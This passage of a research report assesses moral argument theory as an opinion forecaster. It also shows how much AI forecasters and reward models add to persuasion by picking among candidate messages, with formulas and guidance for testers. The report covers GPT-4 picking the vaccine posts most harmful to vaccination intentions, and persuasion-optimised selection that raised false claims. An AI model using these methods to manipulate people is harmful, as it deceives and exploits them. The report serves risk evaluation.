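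The preregistered criterion for success was a lower mean squared error than the no-change forecast. The method narrowly met it, with a typical error of 5.4 points instead of 5.7. It tied with the trend projection. Strimling and colleagues had expected the tie because two or three years is too short for the two methods to diverge much.

The preregistered analysis didn't include any of the figures for direction and variance. The 68% and 60% correspond to 41 and 36 correct answers out of 60, and many of the questions cover related subjects, so a gap of five answers isn't strong evidence that forecasts based on arguments are more accurate than forecasts based on trends.

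The lower half of the table leaves out 14 opinions about police violence, the treatment of Black Americans, and free speech for racists and for people who advocate a military takeover. Strimling and colleagues argue that the attack on the US Capitol and the protests after George Floyd's murder changed these opinions suddenly, while their theory is about slow change. Leaving them out is reasonable for investigating the theory, but nobody forecasting in 2018 could have known which questions to exclude. Someone deciding whether to rely on the method should therefore expect something closer to 68% than to 76%.

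The survey's move to the web, along with a fall in its response rate from 60% to 17%, probably added to every method's errors.

A harder comparison would be with a rule that every opinion becomes more liberal at the same speed. A forecaster could get many directions right from a general hunch about liberalisation, as with the language models in the GSS backtest. Moral argument theory's distinctive claim is about which opinions will move fastest, and neither of the two rival forecasts tests that directly.

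### A reversal that the theory doesn't allow for

Acceptance of same-sex relations, the theory's best-known example, has since fallen. It has a large argument advantage, so the formula can only forecast a rise, and it would have missed the fall in the 2024 GSS, as GPT-4o did. Support hasn't recovered. Gallup found 65% support for same-sex marriage in 2026, six points below its peak, and PRRI's *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026) also reports that support for LGBTQ rights has dipped since 2022.

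The split by party is a bigger problem for the theory than the overall fall. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) reports that 37% of Republicans now support same-sex marriage in Gallup's polling, down from more than half about four years earlier. Support among Democrats is 87%. In the model's equation for conservatives, support can't fall while liberals are ahead, because every term on the right-hand side is positive. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may have left the Republican Party, which would lower its figure without anyone changing their mind, but switching parties can't lower the national figure.

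Strimling and colleagues respond to cases like this by arguing that events influence opinion only temporarily, while arguments continue to influence it. If they are right, acceptance should start rising again. Their published forecasts run to 2030, and they expected their method to become more accurate than trend projection from 2022 onwards, so the newer GSS rounds test the theory better than the 2021 round did.

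### The pattern in other countries

The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues tested the theory outside the United States, which makes it less likely that the pattern is just a feature of American politics. It covered 33 moral issues in 94 societies, using large international surveys that began in the 1980s. The argument scores came from 965 people in the United States and Greece, who rated how well each kind of argument applied to each side, using a five-point scale instead of a tick-list. The scores from the two countries were almost identical.

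The preregistered analysis used two smaller sets of issues. On ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, the correlation between argument advantage and the speed of change was 0.87. On 15 issues from the International Social Survey Programme, it was 0.54, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.83. With all the data for all 33 issues, the correlation was 0.63. Acceptance of homosexuality had the largest argument advantage and changed fastest, with the odds of acceptance nearly doubling every ten years.

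The clearest miss was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Individualizing arguments strongly favour equal rights, but support for equal rights fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing migration raised economic and social worries that their list of moral arguments leaves out. A forecaster would need to know in advance when conditions like these matter more than moral arguments, and can't learn that from the argument scores.

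The researchers preregistered the study, but the opinion changes had already happened, so it tests how well the theory fits the past, not how well it forecasts. It also doesn't show what is driving the change. Each opinion's advantage in binding arguments, scored in the same way, had a correlation of −0.65 with change, about as strong as the positive correlation. Opinion may therefore be moving towards fairness, away from authority and purity, or both. Cohort replacement could also produce the pattern if each generation cares more about fairness than the one before it. Only an experiment can show whether the arguments themselves change people's minds.

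### Do the arguments change minds?

For an experiment reported in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) recruited Americans in 2018 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They asked participants how far they agreed with nine moral positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Some positions were typically liberal, such as legal same-sex marriage and universal healthcare, and others were typically conservative, such as banning pornography and protecting military spending.

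A week later, the participants rated the same positions again. Jansson and Strimling had assigned them at random to see no arguments, a short binding argument for every position, or a short individualizing argument for every position. For same-sex marriage, the individualizing argument was that banning it is discrimination. The binding argument was that stable marriages make for a stable society. The analysis covers the 375 people who finished both surveys and passed two attention checks. Their agreement changed as follows, averaged over the nine positions:

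| | No argument | Binding | Individualizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

The effect of an argument is the difference from the no-argument group. On a 200-point scale, individualizing arguments moved conservatives by 9.2 points and liberals by 8.9, or about 4.5 pp each on a scale from 0 to 100. Binding arguments moved conservatives by 8 points (4 pp) and had no clear effect on liberals. The theory's second and fourth assumptions predict this pattern.

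Random assignment means these arguments caused the difference among these participants. But participants gave their second ratings straight after reading, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasted a week, let alone the years over which national opinion shifts. Nobody argued back, either. Most people hear arguments from both sides, which may cancel out much of the gain.

The forecaster compares opinions by their argument advantage, whereas the experiment compared two kinds of argument for the same opinions. Some of these were opinions that people rarely defend on grounds of harm or fairness, and the results were too noisy to show whether individualizing arguments worked as well for them as for the others. So the experiment supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that it accounts for the trends.

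### What a campaigner would gain

Together, the forecasting tests and the experiment make it likely that argument advantage predicts opinion change partly because it picks out a real cause, and one that people can act on. The researchers' own institute already presents it that way. A policy brief in Swedish from the Institute for Futures Studies, where Strimling works, recommends the method to marketers and opinion-formers as well as to public authorities. It advises them to check which moral principles their messages activate and how widely people share those principles. (The brief also describes the method as more accurate than trend analysis, citing the 68% and 76%, though the two tied on the preregistered measure.)

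The simplest use is to choose the right kind of argument for an audience. Someone addressing liberals should talk about harm and fairness, even when defending a conservative position. This may not come naturally, since conservatives in Jansson and Strimling's pilot study of 88 people used binding and individualizing arguments equally often. About half of their arguments would therefore be of a kind that doesn't move liberals. A moral questionnaire would allow finer targeting. Among participants who saw individualizing arguments, those who scored one point higher on individualizing concerns (on a scale from 0 to 5) moved about 11 points further on the 200-point scale.

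A campaigner could also use the scores to decide which causes to fund, or encourage discussion of an issue whose arguments already favour the campaign. In the formal model, more discussion raises $d$, the chance that someone hears an argument. "This process can't work unless people are actually discussing it," Strimling told Nautilus, a science magazine, in 2019. The evidence that more discussion speeds up change is weaker. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics more often held more liberal opinions, but that discussion made little difference to conservatives' opinions. That pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because committed liberals enjoy talking about politics.

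Changing the argument advantage itself would be much harder. If a campaign raised the advantage in the earlier example from 0.3 to 0.4, the fitted values would put support after ten years at just under 80% instead of just over 75%. But this would require an extra tenth of the public to see every individualizing argument on the list as supporting the campaign's side. Strimling doubts that campaigners have much room here: "You're kind of stuck with the arguments that fit your position." Even the 4 pp gain would be uncertain, because $\beta$ comes from comparing issues, not from changing the arguments on any one of them. The formula gives a trend forecast, and treating it as an effect forecast would assume that the whole correlation is causal.

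The method also doesn't generate messages. A campaigner who decides to use a fairness argument could write thousands of different ones, and the tick-list can't show which would work best. The kind of argument doesn't settle how well a message will work, either. On three of Jansson and Strimling's nine issues, the binding argument appeared to move liberals and conservatives in the same direction, contrary to the theory, though single-issue results are noisy.

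Software can already write the candidate arguments. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes a system that composes an argument for a chosen side while appealing to chosen moral concerns. Its developers used it to produce 60 arguments on ten topics, then had liberals and conservatives rank them. Current chatbots can write such arguments on request and can also sort arguments by the moral concern they appeal to. When Jansson and Strimling asked GPT-4 to do this with their arguments, it labelled all of them as intended. So a tool that combined the theory with a language model could pick the kind of argument, write many versions and check that each is of the right kind. It would still need a reliable forecast of which version moves people most.

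### Giving reasons or manipulating?

There is a good case that using this knowledge is ordinary reason-giving. Saying that a law treats people unfairly gives listeners a reason, and they can judge whether it's true and how much it matters. Teachers and lawyers also choose reasons that their audience will find relevant. If a campaigner told an audience, "I'm making the fairness case because I know you care about fairness", the argument would lose little of its force. The policy brief advises lawmakers to base reforms on values that most people accept, which is close to a common ideal of democratic debate.

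One reason to call it manipulation is that the arguments may persuade people without much reasoning. Jansson and Strimling suggest that people accept arguments that "feel right" to them. A claim of unfairness counts as a fairness argument even if it is false. In the institute's summary of the experiment, *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, Strimling describes "a built-in moral tilt in the debate". An opinion can gain from that tilt because the reasons against it appeal to fewer people, even if those reasons are sound.

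The experiment's binding argument for universal healthcare shows the danger. It presented the policy as a way of "purifying America from some of its most infectious diseases", which it said were spread by people without insurance. Treating infections does protect other people, but the wording invites disgust at the uninsured, whom the policy is meant to help. A campaigner who supports universal healthcare because it is fair, but sends this message only to voters with high purity scores, is manipulating them by most definitions. The campaigner is hiding the real reason and relying on a reaction that he or she may think is unjustified.

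Matching arguments to an audience is therefore not manipulative in itself. It becomes manipulative when the campaigner doesn't believe the argument, or relies on its wording to persuade people when its reasons can't. Someone approving such a tool can't tell whether its use is manipulative from the kind of argument it recommends, and has to read the messages people write with it.

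## Measuring how much persuasion the forecaster's rankings add

A campaigner who has chosen the right kind of argument must still choose among thousands of ways to word it. Testing every version on real people would show which works best, but Bickley points out that such experiments take a lot of time and money. With an effect forecaster, the campaigner can score every version and send the one with the highest score. How much persuasion this *selection* adds depends on how closely the scores follow the versions' real effects and on how much those effects differ, since even a perfect forecaster adds nothing if all the versions work equally well.

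Testers can measure the added persuasion in two steps, by first checking the rankings and then measuring the extra opinion change they produce.

### How well GPT-4 ranks messages

Hewitt and colleagues ran the largest check of this kind, using GPT-4 to simulate survey experiments. The version that *Nature* published in July 2026, with Ashokkumar as lead author, again covers 70 experiments, now with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions were about as accurate as the average of many people's forecasts.

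GPT-4 stayed accurate on studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended, so leaked answers don't explain its accuracy. In the 2024 preprint, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.85 overall. GPT-4 therefore does well on the most direct test of causal knowledge.

A high correlation across many experiments can hide bad rankings within each one. Suppose three messages about parking charges move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and three messages about an unfamiliar tax move it by 9, 10 and 11. A forecaster predicts 3, 2 and 1 for the parking messages and 11, 10 and 9 for the tax messages. Both rankings are backwards, yet the predictions correlate with the real effects at 0.92, because the forecaster correctly predicts that opinion moves more on the tax than on parking charges. A tax campaign that used the forecaster's top-ranked message would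 be using the least persuasive of the three.

Megastudies are a better guide to what a campaigner would gain, because they test many treatments against the same outcome. The *Nature* version includes 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's correlations were lower there than in the main archive, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. One likely reason is that knowing which topics and outcomes are easy to shift, the easy part of the task, doesn't help within a megastudy.

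GPT-4 also overestimated the size of the effects. If the exaggeration is uniform, it doesn't change which message is selected, since doubling every score leaves the same message ranked first. But anyone who takes the expected gain directly from the forecasts will overestimate it.

#### The vaccine test

Hewitt and colleagues also examined how someone could misuse such predictions. They had GPT-4 predict how vaccine-related posts would affect people's intention to get vaccinated, which an experiment had already measured. In the 2024 preprint, predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.49. The five posts GPT-4 picked as most harmful had lowered vaccination intentions by 2.77 percentage points.

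The 0.49 correlation is more useful than the 0.85 for judging selection, because all the posts concerned one subject. It probably understates GPT-4's skill a little, since sampling noise in the measured effects lowers the correlation.

The 2.77 pp measures real harm, since GPT-4 chose the posts by its own predictions and lucky results in the experiment could not have inflated the figure. But it is harder to interpret, because part of the harm would have come from any post in the set. If the average post lowered intentions by 1 pp, for example, GPT-4's ranking added 1.77 pp and the posts' writers were responsible for the rest. Crediting a forecaster with the full effect of its picks assumes that its user would otherwise have sent nothing.

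Developers can try to block requests like these on the models they host, but the *Nature* version found that prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also predicted experiments well.

#### What fine-tuning adds

GPT-4 had no special training for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested how much such training helps. They built SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and fine-tuned language models on the individual answers. On unseen studies, their best model, Socrates-Qwen-14B, matched the distribution of people's answers better than the model they started from, by 26% according to one version of the paper and 36% according to another.

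The improvement was 71% when the training data included some of a study's conditions and the test used the others. A campaign could be in a similar position if it tested twenty messages on real people, fine-tuned a model on the results and used the model to score a thousand more.

Testers who want to know how much fine-tuning adds to persuasion should compare the ranking correlation before and after fine-tuning, because these percentages don't measure how much better the model ranks messages. Fine-tuning could teach a model that most people answer "somewhat agree" whatever they read. Its predicted answers would then match the real ones more closely in every condition, but it would be no better at predicting which message moves people most.

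### From a correlation to a gain

Suppose a campaigner has $k$ candidate messages. Their true effects have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both in percentage points. The forecaster gives each message a score $S$, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores correlate with the true effects at $r$. If the relationship is a straight line, the expected effect of a message with score $S$ is

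$$E[\text{effect} \mid S] = \mu + r\sigma S$$

So a message that scores one standard deviation above average should move opinion by $r\sigma$ more than the average message does. The campaigner sends the message with the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of $k$ scores is on average $e_k$, the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. Putting $e_k$ in place of $S$ and subtracting the average effect gives

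$$\text{expected gain} \approx r \times \sigma \times e_k$$

When $r = 0$, the forecaster chooses at random, so the gain is zero. When $r = 1$, it always chooses the best candidate.

Suppose a forecaster has $r = 0.5$, close to GPT-4's figure for the vaccine posts, and the candidates' true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp. For 12 candidates, $e_k$ is 1.63, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.63, or 1.2 pp. A perfect forecaster's expected gain from the same messages would be 2.4 pp.

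| Candidates | 2 | 5 | 12 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e_k$ | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Gain (pp) if $r = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1.5$ | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Writing more candidate messages soon stops helping much. Going from 12 to 1,000 only doubles the gain, and going from 12 to 24 adds about as much as raising $r$ from 0.5 to 0.6. But a language model can write a thousand messages very cheaply, so writing more may still be worthwhile for someone who can't improve the forecaster.

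The formula depends on several assumptions:

- *The correlation comes from similar messages.* A value of $r$ measured across many issues, like the 0.92 in the parking and tax example, can be badly wrong for messages on one issue.
- *The candidates really differ.* Twelve light rewordings of one message have a very small $\sigma$, even if messages on the issue vary widely in general.
- *The straight line holds for the highest scores.* The best of 12 candidates scores about 1.6 standard deviations above average, where testers have plenty of data. The best of 10,000 scores nearly 4 above. It may be an odd message that the forecaster overrates, so the formula is less reliable for very large searches.
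- *People read the message.* If a campaign reaches a tenth of voters, a gain of 1.2 pp among readers is 0.12 pp among voters.

Testers can also get the gain wrong by correcting only one of $r$ and $\sigma$ for measurement noise. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 pp and an experiment estimates each message's effect with a standard error of 2 pp, the estimates will have a standard deviation of 2.5 pp, and a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. The two errors cancel when $r$ and $\sigma$ are multiplied, since 0.3 × 2.5 and 0.5 × 1.5 are both 0.75. Testers can therefore use the observed figures for both or correct both. Correcting only the correlation would give a gain of 2.0 pp for 12 candidates instead of the correct 1.2 pp.

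Forecast scores exaggerate the gain, even when they are right on average. Suppose each score is the message's true effect plus a random error, and the standard deviation is 1.5 pp for the true effects and 2.6 pp for the errors. The scores then have a standard deviation of 3 pp and correlate with the true effects at 0.5. The top score among 12 messages will be about 4.9 pp above the average score, but that message's true effect will be only about 1.2 pp above average. Most of the apparent lead is error, because a message is more likely to rank first when the forecaster overrates it.

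### A direct measurement

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from selection in conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. UK adults discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them. They rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the persuasive effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The three studies together had 76,977 participants and covered 707 issues.

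The researchers built a reward model from 56,283 conversations in the first study. They trained GPT-4o to predict, after each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be, given only the conversation up to that point. To stop it from fitting quirks of the data, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next reply. In the later studies, a second model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies to each message from the participant, who saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

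Each conversation was randomly assigned to use either replies selected by the reward model or ordinary replies from the same language model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of selection. Among open models, selection added 2.32 pp to a baseline effect of 7.3 pp, an increase of about a third. Among frontier models (the most capable commercial ones, along with the older GPT-3.5), it added 0.63 pp to a baseline of 9.8 pp, an increase of about 6%.

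The results for each model, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Candidates per turn | Ordinary replies | Selected replies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 12 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
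| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

Using the reward model to select replies made Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the table, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could use this method to build highly persuasive systems. That is true of the model that writes the replies, but the reward model in this experiment was a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Anyone copying the method would need either permission to fine-tune a commercial model or an open model that predicts about as well.

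#### Why frontier models gained less

Dividing a gain by $e_k$ gives $r \times \sigma$, which can be compared across tests that used different numbers of candidates. For the open models, $r \times \sigma$ is 2.32 / 1.63 = 1.42 pp. For the frontier models in the 20-candidate test, where the average gain was 0.80 pp, it is 0.80 / 1.87 = 0.43 pp. The frontier models offered more candidates per turn, but their $r \times \sigma$ was less than a third as large. Either the reward model ranked their replies less accurately, or the replies differed less in persuasiveness.

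Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the replies differed less because commercial developers' training makes a model's answers more consistent. The details of the experiment support this explanation. Most of the reward model's training conversations were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it should have been good at judging that model's replies. Yet using it to choose among them produced no clear gain in either test.

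Replies with about half the variety could account for the whole gap between open and frontier models. In the earlier example, true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 pp and the forecaster's errors one of 2.6 pp. If the standard deviation of true effects halves to 0.75 pp and the errors stay the same, $r$ also falls, from 0.5 to 0.28, because the errors are now larger relative to the differences between replies. So $r \times \sigma$ drops from 0.75 to 0.21, a fall of more than 70%.

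GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were the most persuasive models before selection, and they gained the most from it in the test with 20 candidates. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that frontier models may already be about as persuasive as they can be. If they were, the most persuasive models should have gained the least.

The small frontier gain is therefore not a reliable estimate of what selection could add to a frontier model. The researchers instructed each model to use one of eight persuasion strategies, and the reward model chose only among replies written under the same instruction. They expect selection across instructions to work better. Including both storytelling and statistical replies among the candidates would raise $\sigma$ in the formula, and a user could easily do this by varying the prompt.

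#### Small gains at every turn

The formula describes a single choice, but the conversations averaged seven turns. For the open models, selection added 2.32 pp over a conversation, or about 0.33 pp per turn if each turn contributed equally. Most experiments could not detect an effect that small in a single message.

Choosing a reply at every turn also gains more than writing 12 complete conversations and choosing the best. If the turns' contributions vary independently, good and bad replies partly cancel out, so the standard deviation for seven turns together is only $\sqrt{7}$ times that for one turn. A single choice among whole conversations would therefore gain 2.32 / $\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.9 pp, if the ranking were equally accurate. So a test on single messages could seriously understate how much the same forecaster would add to a chatbot.

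These gains come from ratings participants gave right after the conversation. In the first study, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the extra persuasion from selection fades at the same rate, the 2.32 pp gain would shrink to 0.8–1.0 pp. The participants were also paid volunteers in an online study, and many people would never discuss politics with a chatbot for nine minutes.

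#### Why imitation didn't work

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training the open models to imitate successful persuasion. They selected conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their background and earlier views would predict, took the top quarter, and fine-tuned the models on 9,270 of them. This added 0.26 pp, which was not statistically significant.

The selection formula suggests a reason. How far one person moves depends mostly on that person. The study's standard errors imply that participants' final ratings varied by about 15 points even after allowing for their first ratings. Suppose that the conversations' own effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 pp. The correlation between a person's shift and the quality of the conversation would then be only about 0.1. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the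 chosen conversations would really be better than average by

$$0.1 \times 1.5 \times 1.27 \approx 0.2 \text{ pp}$$

Even imitating them perfectly would add only that much. The reward model learned from the same kind of noisy data, but that data included failures as well as successes, and the differences between people partly average out across tens of thousands of conversations.

This failure is not evidence against *transfer*, because the models learned to imitate rather than to forecast. Testing for transfer would have required having the reward model write the replies itself, but the experimenters used it only to choose among them.

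### What selection does to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each factual claim the models made. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the same messages, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. In the open models' conversations, selection lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. It had no clear effect on accuracy in the frontier models' conversations, where it also changed persuasion much less.

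Nobody trained the reward model to prefer falsehoods. Its training target was opinion change, and whether a claim was true played no part in the score. It might seem that a score which ignores truth would leave accuracy alone, but that only happens if the score and accuracy are unrelated among the candidates. The same reasoning that gives the gain in persuasion also gives the change in any other quality $A$ of the messages:

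$$\text{change in } A \approx r_{SA} \times \sigma_A \times e_k$$

where $r_{SA}$ is the correlation between the forecaster's score and $A$, and $\sigma_A$ is the standard deviation of $A$ among the candidates. If the share of accurate claims has a standard deviation of 20 pp from one reply to another, a correlation of −0.07 is enough to produce the fall that the researchers found with 12 candidates. A developer looking through scored replies would almost certainly not notice such a weak relationship. With 1,000 candidates, both the persuasive gain and the loss of accuracy would about double.

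The extra false claims probably didn't make the replies more persuasive. Selected replies from the open models contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent evidence wherever that would help, the share of accurate claims fell by a further 2.5 pp, but the model became no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that the reward model favoured replies with many claims, and that more of those claims were wrong.

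If so, a developer can remove most of the harm to accuracy by discarding candidates that contain false claims before ranking the rest. Discarding half of 20 candidates lowers $e_k$ from 1.87 to 1.54, so the persuasive gain falls by less than a fifth, provided that the accurate replies are as persuasive and as varied as the others. An honest campaign would therefore lose little by using the filter. But the filter wouldn't make the system much less persuasive, and it would let through messages that manipulate people with true statements.

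The imitation training raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points, even though the training conversations were chosen because they had persuaded people. So training on persuasion data doesn't always make a model less accurate, and testers have to measure accuracy separately for each training method.

### Testing another forecaster

A tester can often do the ranking step with published experiments that the forecaster can't have seen. The number of messages matters more than the number of experiments. With 50 messages on one issue and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.68. For 12 candidates with a standard deviation of 1.5 pp, the gain would then be between 0.6 and 1.7 pp. That range is narrow enough to rule out a very large gain but too wide to choose between two similar forecasters.

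Measuring the gain directly requires many participants, because people differ so much more than messages do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain $g$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

$$n \approx 15.7 \times \left(\frac{s}{g}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for their first ones. With $s$ at 15 points, as in the conversation study, detecting a gain of 1.2 pp takes about 2,450 people per group, and detecting 0.6 pp takes about 9,800. The test of frontier models with 12 candidates had only about 2,000 per group. Its result of −0.08 pp had a 95% interval from −1.05 to 0.88, so it doesn't conflict with the gain of 0.80 pp in the larger test that followed. Someone who ran only the smaller test might have wrongly approved the forecaster as harmless.

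Simulated answers sometimes approximate people's behaviour but are an unreliable substitute for real participants' answers, according to van Loon and Kanopka (2026) in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. The paper studies ways of combining the two. For example, a tester can average a large number of predicted answers, then correct that average by the typical gap between predicted and real answers among actual participants. When the predictions track individuals well, the gap varies less than the answers do, so the estimate becomes more precise. The gain in precision may be small here, since participants' first ratings already explain much of the variation in their final ratings.

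The comparison group should receive a message picked at random from the candidates the forecaster ranked, all written by the same writer under the same instructions. Comparing the top-ranked message with no message would credit the forecaster with the writer's work, as with the 2.77 pp figure in the vaccine test. Comparing it with an old leaflet would mix the benefit of choosing well with the benefit of a better writer.

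Testers should also give the forecaster the advantages a determined user would have, by fine-tuning it on results for some of the messages, drawing candidates from varied prompts and, if people will use it in a chatbot, selecting at every turn. Once they have estimated $r \times \sigma$ under those conditions, they can multiply it by $e_k$ to predict the gain from any number of candidates. For very large numbers, they should check the prediction by adding a group that receives the message the forecaster ranks highest out of several thousand, because that message may be an odd one that persuades nobody, or may work much better than the formula predicts.

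## Comparing the forecaster with other sources of persuasive power

Selection by a forecaster can make messages more persuasive, but a would-be persuader may be able to gain as much in other ways.

### Persuaders who can't forecast

Professional persuaders are poor at predicting which messages will persuade people. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) compared people's predictions for 172 campaign messages on 21 issues with the results of survey experiments. The 1,524 practitioners, who worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, made 22,763 predictions, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442. Both groups did barely better than chance.

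Yet campaign messages change minds. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment in which a video of less than a minute raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 13.5 percentage points. People can evidently make persuasive messages without being able to tell which will persuade most.

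Practitioners do better in some other fields. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people predicted the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and behavioural-science practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better than academics at spotting the most effective interventions, which is the skill needed for selection.

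Language models can also write better than they predict. Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected pairs of tweets that the same company had posted within 45 days of each other. The two tweets had similar content but very different numbers of likes. Even with ten examples to learn from, GPT-4 picked the more popular tweet only about 56% of the time. But when GPT-4 rewrote the less popular tweets, its ratings implied that the new version would beat the original about 80% of the time. (The judge was a model trained on like counts, and likes are only a rough measure of persuasion.)

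Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. GPT-5 changed people's beliefs in short conversations. About half the people barely changed their beliefs, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted. Language models that were only prompted to play the listener didn't reproduce these patterns. A simulator that kept explicit probabilities for a set of related beliefs came much closer to doing so.

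So persuading people doesn't require skill at forecasting. But because practitioners forecast poorly, a good effect forecaster would give campaigns something they lack. GPT-4's correlation of 0.49 on the vaccine posts, though perhaps modest, is probably better than a consultant would achieve by intuition.

### Testing messages on people

Campaigns can make up for poor intuition by running experiments. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. That is roughly 800 people per advertisement, counting control groups.

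A test of that size ranks messages far better than GPT-4 ranked the vaccine posts. If $n$ people read each message, and $s$ and $\sigma$ are again the spread of people's ratings and of the messages' true effects, the measured effects correlate with the true ones at

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2/n}}$$

With $s$ at 15 points and $\sigma$ at 1.5 pp, as in the earlier examples, surveying 800 people per message gives a correlation of 0.94, and surveying 33 per message gives 0.5. A campaign with 12 messages could therefore match a forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 by surveying about 400 people.

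With 1,000 messages, the campaign would need about 33,000 people, while the forecaster would still need none. A forecaster is therefore most useful to someone who wants to search through many messages or doesn't want survey participants to see them. It can also narrow 1,000 candidates to a dozen, which the campaign then tests on people.

### Larger gains from simpler methods

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what several other changes add to an AI system's persuasive effect:

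| Change | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Giving the system information about the listener | 0.43 |

For comparison, selection by the reward model added 2.32 pp for open models and 0.63 pp for frontier models.

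The gain from telling the model to use facts and evidence is measured against a basic prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as it could. The added instruction is a sentence or two long. The researchers needed experiments to find out that it worked, but anybody can now copy it. Moral reframing, a more sophisticated strategy that fits an argument to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic prompt. This strategy is close to what a campaigner using moral argument theory would do.

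The figure for personal information is an average over several methods, none of which added more than 1 percentage point. One method gave the reward model each participant's age, politics and initial views, both in training and when selecting replies, but this evidently did little to improve its selections.

The best simple prompt depends on the model. Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the information prompt raised the effect from 17.4 to 20.3 pp. With GPT-5, it lowered the effect from 20.4 to 11.0 pp. (These figures are changes in the share of people who take the chatbot's side, which tend to be larger than changes on a 0–100 agreement scale.)

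#### The contest with human experts

Information also seems to explain how AI out-persuades skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinion by 5.9 pp more than professional canvassers did and by 4.6 pp more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for them and stood to win cash prizes.

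The researchers then made an AI system write at a debater's pace, with about 50 words per reply and a delay of about 90 seconds. Its advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 pp, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of *accurate* claims accounted for 75%.

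It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people. The limit changed the length, speed and content of replies together, and groups that make more claims may also differ in other ways. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, opinion change was strongly associated with urging people to take a concrete action, but not clearly associated with using more sources and numbers. Whether or not the claims themselves persuade people, the AI was more persuasive than people without a separate model of how opinions change.

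### Does learning to forecast improve writing?

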